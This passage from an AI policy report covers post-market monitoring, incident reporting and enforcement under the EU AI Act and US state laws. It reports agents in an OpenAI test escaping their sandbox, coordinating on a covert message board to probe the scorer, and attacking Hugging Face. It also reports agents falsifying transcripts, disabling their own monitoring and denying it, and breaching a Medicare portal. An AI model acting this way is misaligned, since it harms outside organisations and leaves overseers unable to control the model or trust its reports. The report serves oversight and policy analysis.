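- report how well their safeguards work and how robust they are against misuse;
- connect each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much their models help with biological tasks.

An earlier GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026), covers safeguards in more detail. It recommends shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which safeguards block harmless requests. Without that rate, a classifier that blocked every biology question would get a perfect score. It also recommends that companies report, for each major way they offer the model, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model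 performs afterwards.

One objection to a shared benchmark is that companies would tune their safeguards to it and neglect whatever it leaves out. Publishing detailed biological test questions could also help attackers. An outside body could reduce both problems by keeping part of the test secret and changing it regularly, while providers kept running their own tests. Standardising the reporting format avoids most of these problems, because companies can state the number of testers, the hours they spent and the version they attacked even if they use different questions.

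Sudarshan and Righetti also sketch "safeguard levels" that would combine many results into one rating. It is too early to rely on these levels, though a regulator would find them convenient. A company with strong classifiers and careless vetting could get the same rating as one with weak classifiers and careful vetting, even though they would need to fix different things. Today's evaluations also provide little information about access controls and monitoring, so a combined rating would rest partly on guesses.

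Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code, but providers can adopt most of the reporting now. Heron's company, for example, would have had to fill in one row for its public version and another for its vetted researchers. The second row would have been empty, so the company would have seen the gap before any reviewer did.

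## Monitoring, incidents and enforcement after release

Heron's developer named three events that would undo its justification, but naming them helps only if the company would notice when one occurred. Someone hoping for a bug bounty might report a universal jailbreak within hours. A major DNA supplier could stop screening without telling anyone, so the company would have to check regularly or sign a contract requiring the supplier to warn it. For each event, a provider should decide how it would find out and which employee has to act.

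### Watching a model after release

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects once it is on the market. Signatories use this information to assess whether the model's risk may have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. A provider that sells products built on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must also monitor the model in those products.

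The Code gives eleven example methods. Signatories must take them into account but need not use every one. Some methods rely on other people reporting problems through user feedback, anonymous channels, incident forms or bug bounties. In others, the provider looks for problems itself, for instance by analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy, reading a model's hidden chain of thought, or searching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on forums, malware and outside research, and will usually learn of misuse later.

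Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty does not apply to risks for which the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Without these protections, researchers could lose access for reporting a serious weakness, and signatories would receive mostly favourable findings.

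### When the Model Report has to change

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples are:

- one of the failure conditions in the report has occurred;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training;
- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
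- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The words "or a similar one" make an incident at one company relevant to others. When one company's agents break out of a test environment, every signatory with a similarly capable model has a reason to re-examine its own justification, even if its own agents have caused no such incident.

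If the provider causes the change, for example by giving the model a new tool, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the change. In all other cases, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". Providers could set separate deadlines for restricting the model and updating the report. For example, Heron's developer might promise to switch off biology answers within a day of any failure condition and to finish the updated report within three weeks.

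A signatory must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe for every risk. This deadline will seldom matter for a company that releases models as often as Anthropic, but it matters more for one that keeps selling the same model while adding tools to it.

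The company must also review the safety framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. It must record each case in which it did not follow the framework, and why. That record would be very useful to a regulator, but the Code only requires signatories to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the record.

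### Deadlines for serious incidents

Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
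| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Reports of a death are due later than reports of a hacked database, probably because authorities can still limit the damage from a spreading breach or a failing power grid if they hear about it quickly.

The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company can send its analysis of the root cause later. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and submit a final version within 60 days after that. For example, if a company learns on 1 March that its model helped to disable a regional power grid beyond repair, it must submit the first report by 3 March and updates by 31 March and 28 April. If it resolves the incident on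 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. The Code does not define "resolved", so a company could delay its final report by keeping a case open, although it would still have to send updates.

Reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly also reports later. Signatories therefore commit to recording relevant information before anything goes wrong. The Code explains that the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident.

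### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and the agents had no permitted way to communicate.

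The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July, agents began leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplied their software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of finding a way to cheat the test's automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

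The agents reached the internet through the same service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Later they gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

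When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, it believed that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Many already had the right code but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Protecting the answers better would have helped little, because the agents could already work them out. Much of the pressure came from tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, takes little effort and works before any security control does. OpenAI says it is now expanding that kind of training.

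The harm arose during internal testing. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell was behind most of the attack, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Even perfect post-market monitoring would therefore have missed most of the activity. Several kinds of safeguard that OpenAI used elsewhere were absent or failed.

| Kind of safeguard | During the tests | What OpenAI has changed |
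|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents got around it through unknown flaws in a service that many sandboxes shared | More isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access |
| Refusals, classifiers and other product safeguards | Reduced or switched off, to measure the models' full ability | More training to stop safely and stay within the assigned task |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not running on these tests | Required for all training by reward and all testing that uses tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above |
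| Escalation of warnings | One team saw early signs, but the leaders handling a later outage did not grasp their significance | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it |

OpenAI had a good reason for reducing the refusals, since the Code calls for tests that fully elicit a model's capabilities. But a test that removes the safeguards inside the model leaves only those around it, so the remaining safeguards need to be stronger than in normal use. OpenAI had also left out the monitoring, which it could have kept without affecting the scores.

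Afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This measure is easy to apply, but it might not have prevented the incident. A 100-fold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had started the message board. A provider running tens of thousands of agents at once therefore has to plan for the few that behave worst.

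OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This probably overstates how well the monitoring would do against a new kind of attack, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, replacing the commands they had run with different ones. The falsifications were small, but a monitor that reads only transcripts could miss the commands that were actually run. Providers should compare what agents wrote with independent network records.

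The slow escalation is perhaps the hardest failure in the table to excuse. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents brought down the package service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. If the security team had known about the board, it would have had good reason to keep the tests off.

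OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is the right choice because it errs on the side of safety when staff are unsure. But agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. The agents in July posted about 290 messages in an average half-hour. OpenAI aims to shut down severe cases automatically. It would lose some test runs to false alarms, but the shutdown would not depend on how quickly a person responds.

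METR's investigation was also limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit excluded the earlier warnings, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the planned repairs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reported that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that it had weighed the risk that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

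METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. The late-May sighting and the July outage looked like separate problems, but someone reading about both in a log might have connected them.

### A late warning and a weakened monitor

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

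An organisation can change its passwords and look for other intruders only once it knows about a breach. The Code's deadlines would not necessarily have helped, because they cover only reports to the AI Office and national authorities. A provider's own procedures should therefore require it to tell the victim. The provider also needs a record of which outside systems its agents contact, so that it can detect breaches and warn the organisations affected.

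In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

A monitor that an agent can switch off depends on the agent's good behaviour, so it may not be running when the agent behaves badly. A provider should run the monitor under an account that the agent cannot change and require a person to approve any reduction in coverage. It should also check whether the monitor is still running if flags suddenly stop, for example if a monitor that normally raises 40 minor flags a day raises none.

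### Who signed the Code and what the Commission can do

The European Commission published its first list of the Code's signatories in August 2025, with about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models.

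A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The Commission has warned that such companies may get more requests for information. When a company does sign, the Commission knows what to check, though signing does not prove compliance.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for model providers on 2 August 2026. It can now:

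- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or even to source code;
- require a provider to comply with its duties, or to put mitigations in place if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
- require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

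A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information or for refusing access for an evaluation. The power to withdraw a model is of little use once its weights are public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, which include mitigation. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers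 and companies that build on models.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and Claude models' unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had disclosed documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

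Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and a research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that the duty may not cover future ones. An attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model would test whether the Act applies.

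OpenAI's reporting has varied. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that went beyond what the Act clearly required. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems". The Act does not make fully clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The Code is more specific. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches and covers the entire lifecycle, so a signatory has less room to argue that an attack during testing does not count.

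### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company applies mitigations against catastrophic risk and how it reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

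New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely. The largest differences are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations.

| | EU Code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about mitigations | Every safety mitigation, its robustness and its limitations, for each model | How the company applies mitigations and reviews their adequacy | Much the same as SB 53 |
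| Who sees it | The AI Office in full, the public in summary if necessary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Deadline for an incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The public learns more about a company's general approach under the state laws than under the EU's rules, but the EU's regulator gets far more detail about each model. For example, a published framework might show that a company uses classifiers against biological misuse, while the AI Office should also learn how testers attacked those classifiers and which attacks succeeded. Neither state law sets a minimum strength for the safeguards, so a company with a weak framework can comply by describing it accurately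 and following it.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even when an incident is reportable, the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

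SB 53 has a further category for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside tests designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were doing ordinary work, so they come closer to this definition than those that attacked Hugging Face. But the company makes the first judgement about how much the risk has risen.

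### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions.

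The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

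The reply is partly fair, because Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems and companies that have disclosed nothing may have had similar incidents. But that does not excuse a company for leaving its monitors off, and OpenAI acknowledged in its own account that the incident "should never have occurred". No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct was unlawful.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and it then notified Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI made the connection at least a week after the attack began, and Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

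The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it counted each of a million misled customers instead, they would reach $5 billion. The orders could matter more than either sum, because a judge could make particular safeguards compulsory during testing.

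Other states have acted too, with a coalition of 15 demanding transparency from OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Barmann (2026) noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic support one. Until it does, US testing rules will depend heavily on general laws and on what each state's lawyers choose to pursue.

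### Whether enforcement is too slow or too burdensome

Critics who find enforcement too slow can point out that the EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and that the worst known incident happened in the final weeks of that period. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. By then, both companies had released more capable models than those involved in the incidents.

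Staffing is a real constraint as well. In 2025, the AI Office had roughly 125 employees, and many of them worked on research funding and other matters. METR's on-site work took up to 18 person-days and covered one week of one incident. At that rate, investigating 80 incidents at a single company would take

80 × 18 = 1,440 person-days,

or about six and a half years of work for one person. A regulator would have to choose the most serious cases and rely on the company's own analysis for the rest.

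Sceptics of regulation reply that companies act without it. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement one day after making the connection. It had paused training and announced most of its new safeguards within two days of the AI Office's first requests, so those requests cannot have caused the changes. Writing reports also takes time from the engineers who repair safeguards. A rule can also reassure people without protecting them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this reason for vetoing an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, which he feared would create "a false sense of security".

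Enforcement can also punish companies for being open. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, and the state would have had much less evidence against a company that had kept quiet. In July, KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment. If disclosure leads to lawsuits and silence doesn't, other companies will disclose less.

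The evidence supports the complaint about delay more strongly than the complaint about burden. An initial incident report has seven items, and a company may say it does not yet know some of the answers. This is a small burden compared with halting a training run, and it falls on a few very large firms, since the Code lets smaller ones submit less detailed Model Reports. Voluntary disclosure has also been far from complete, if California is right that the public heard of only a third of OpenAI's incidents.

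But hiring more officials would not by itself reduce risk much. The AI Office needs people who can read an agent's transcripts and tell whether a monitor was running. It also needs to hear about incidents during testing, because the worst harm so far began there. Legislators could require every frontier developer to report loss of control and near misses confidentially, whether or not the model is on the market. The Code's signatories already understand that reporting an incident is not an admission of fault, and legislators could bar prosecutors from treating it as one. Hiding an incident would then be illegal, and a company that reported one promptly would be no worse off than competitors that stayed silent.
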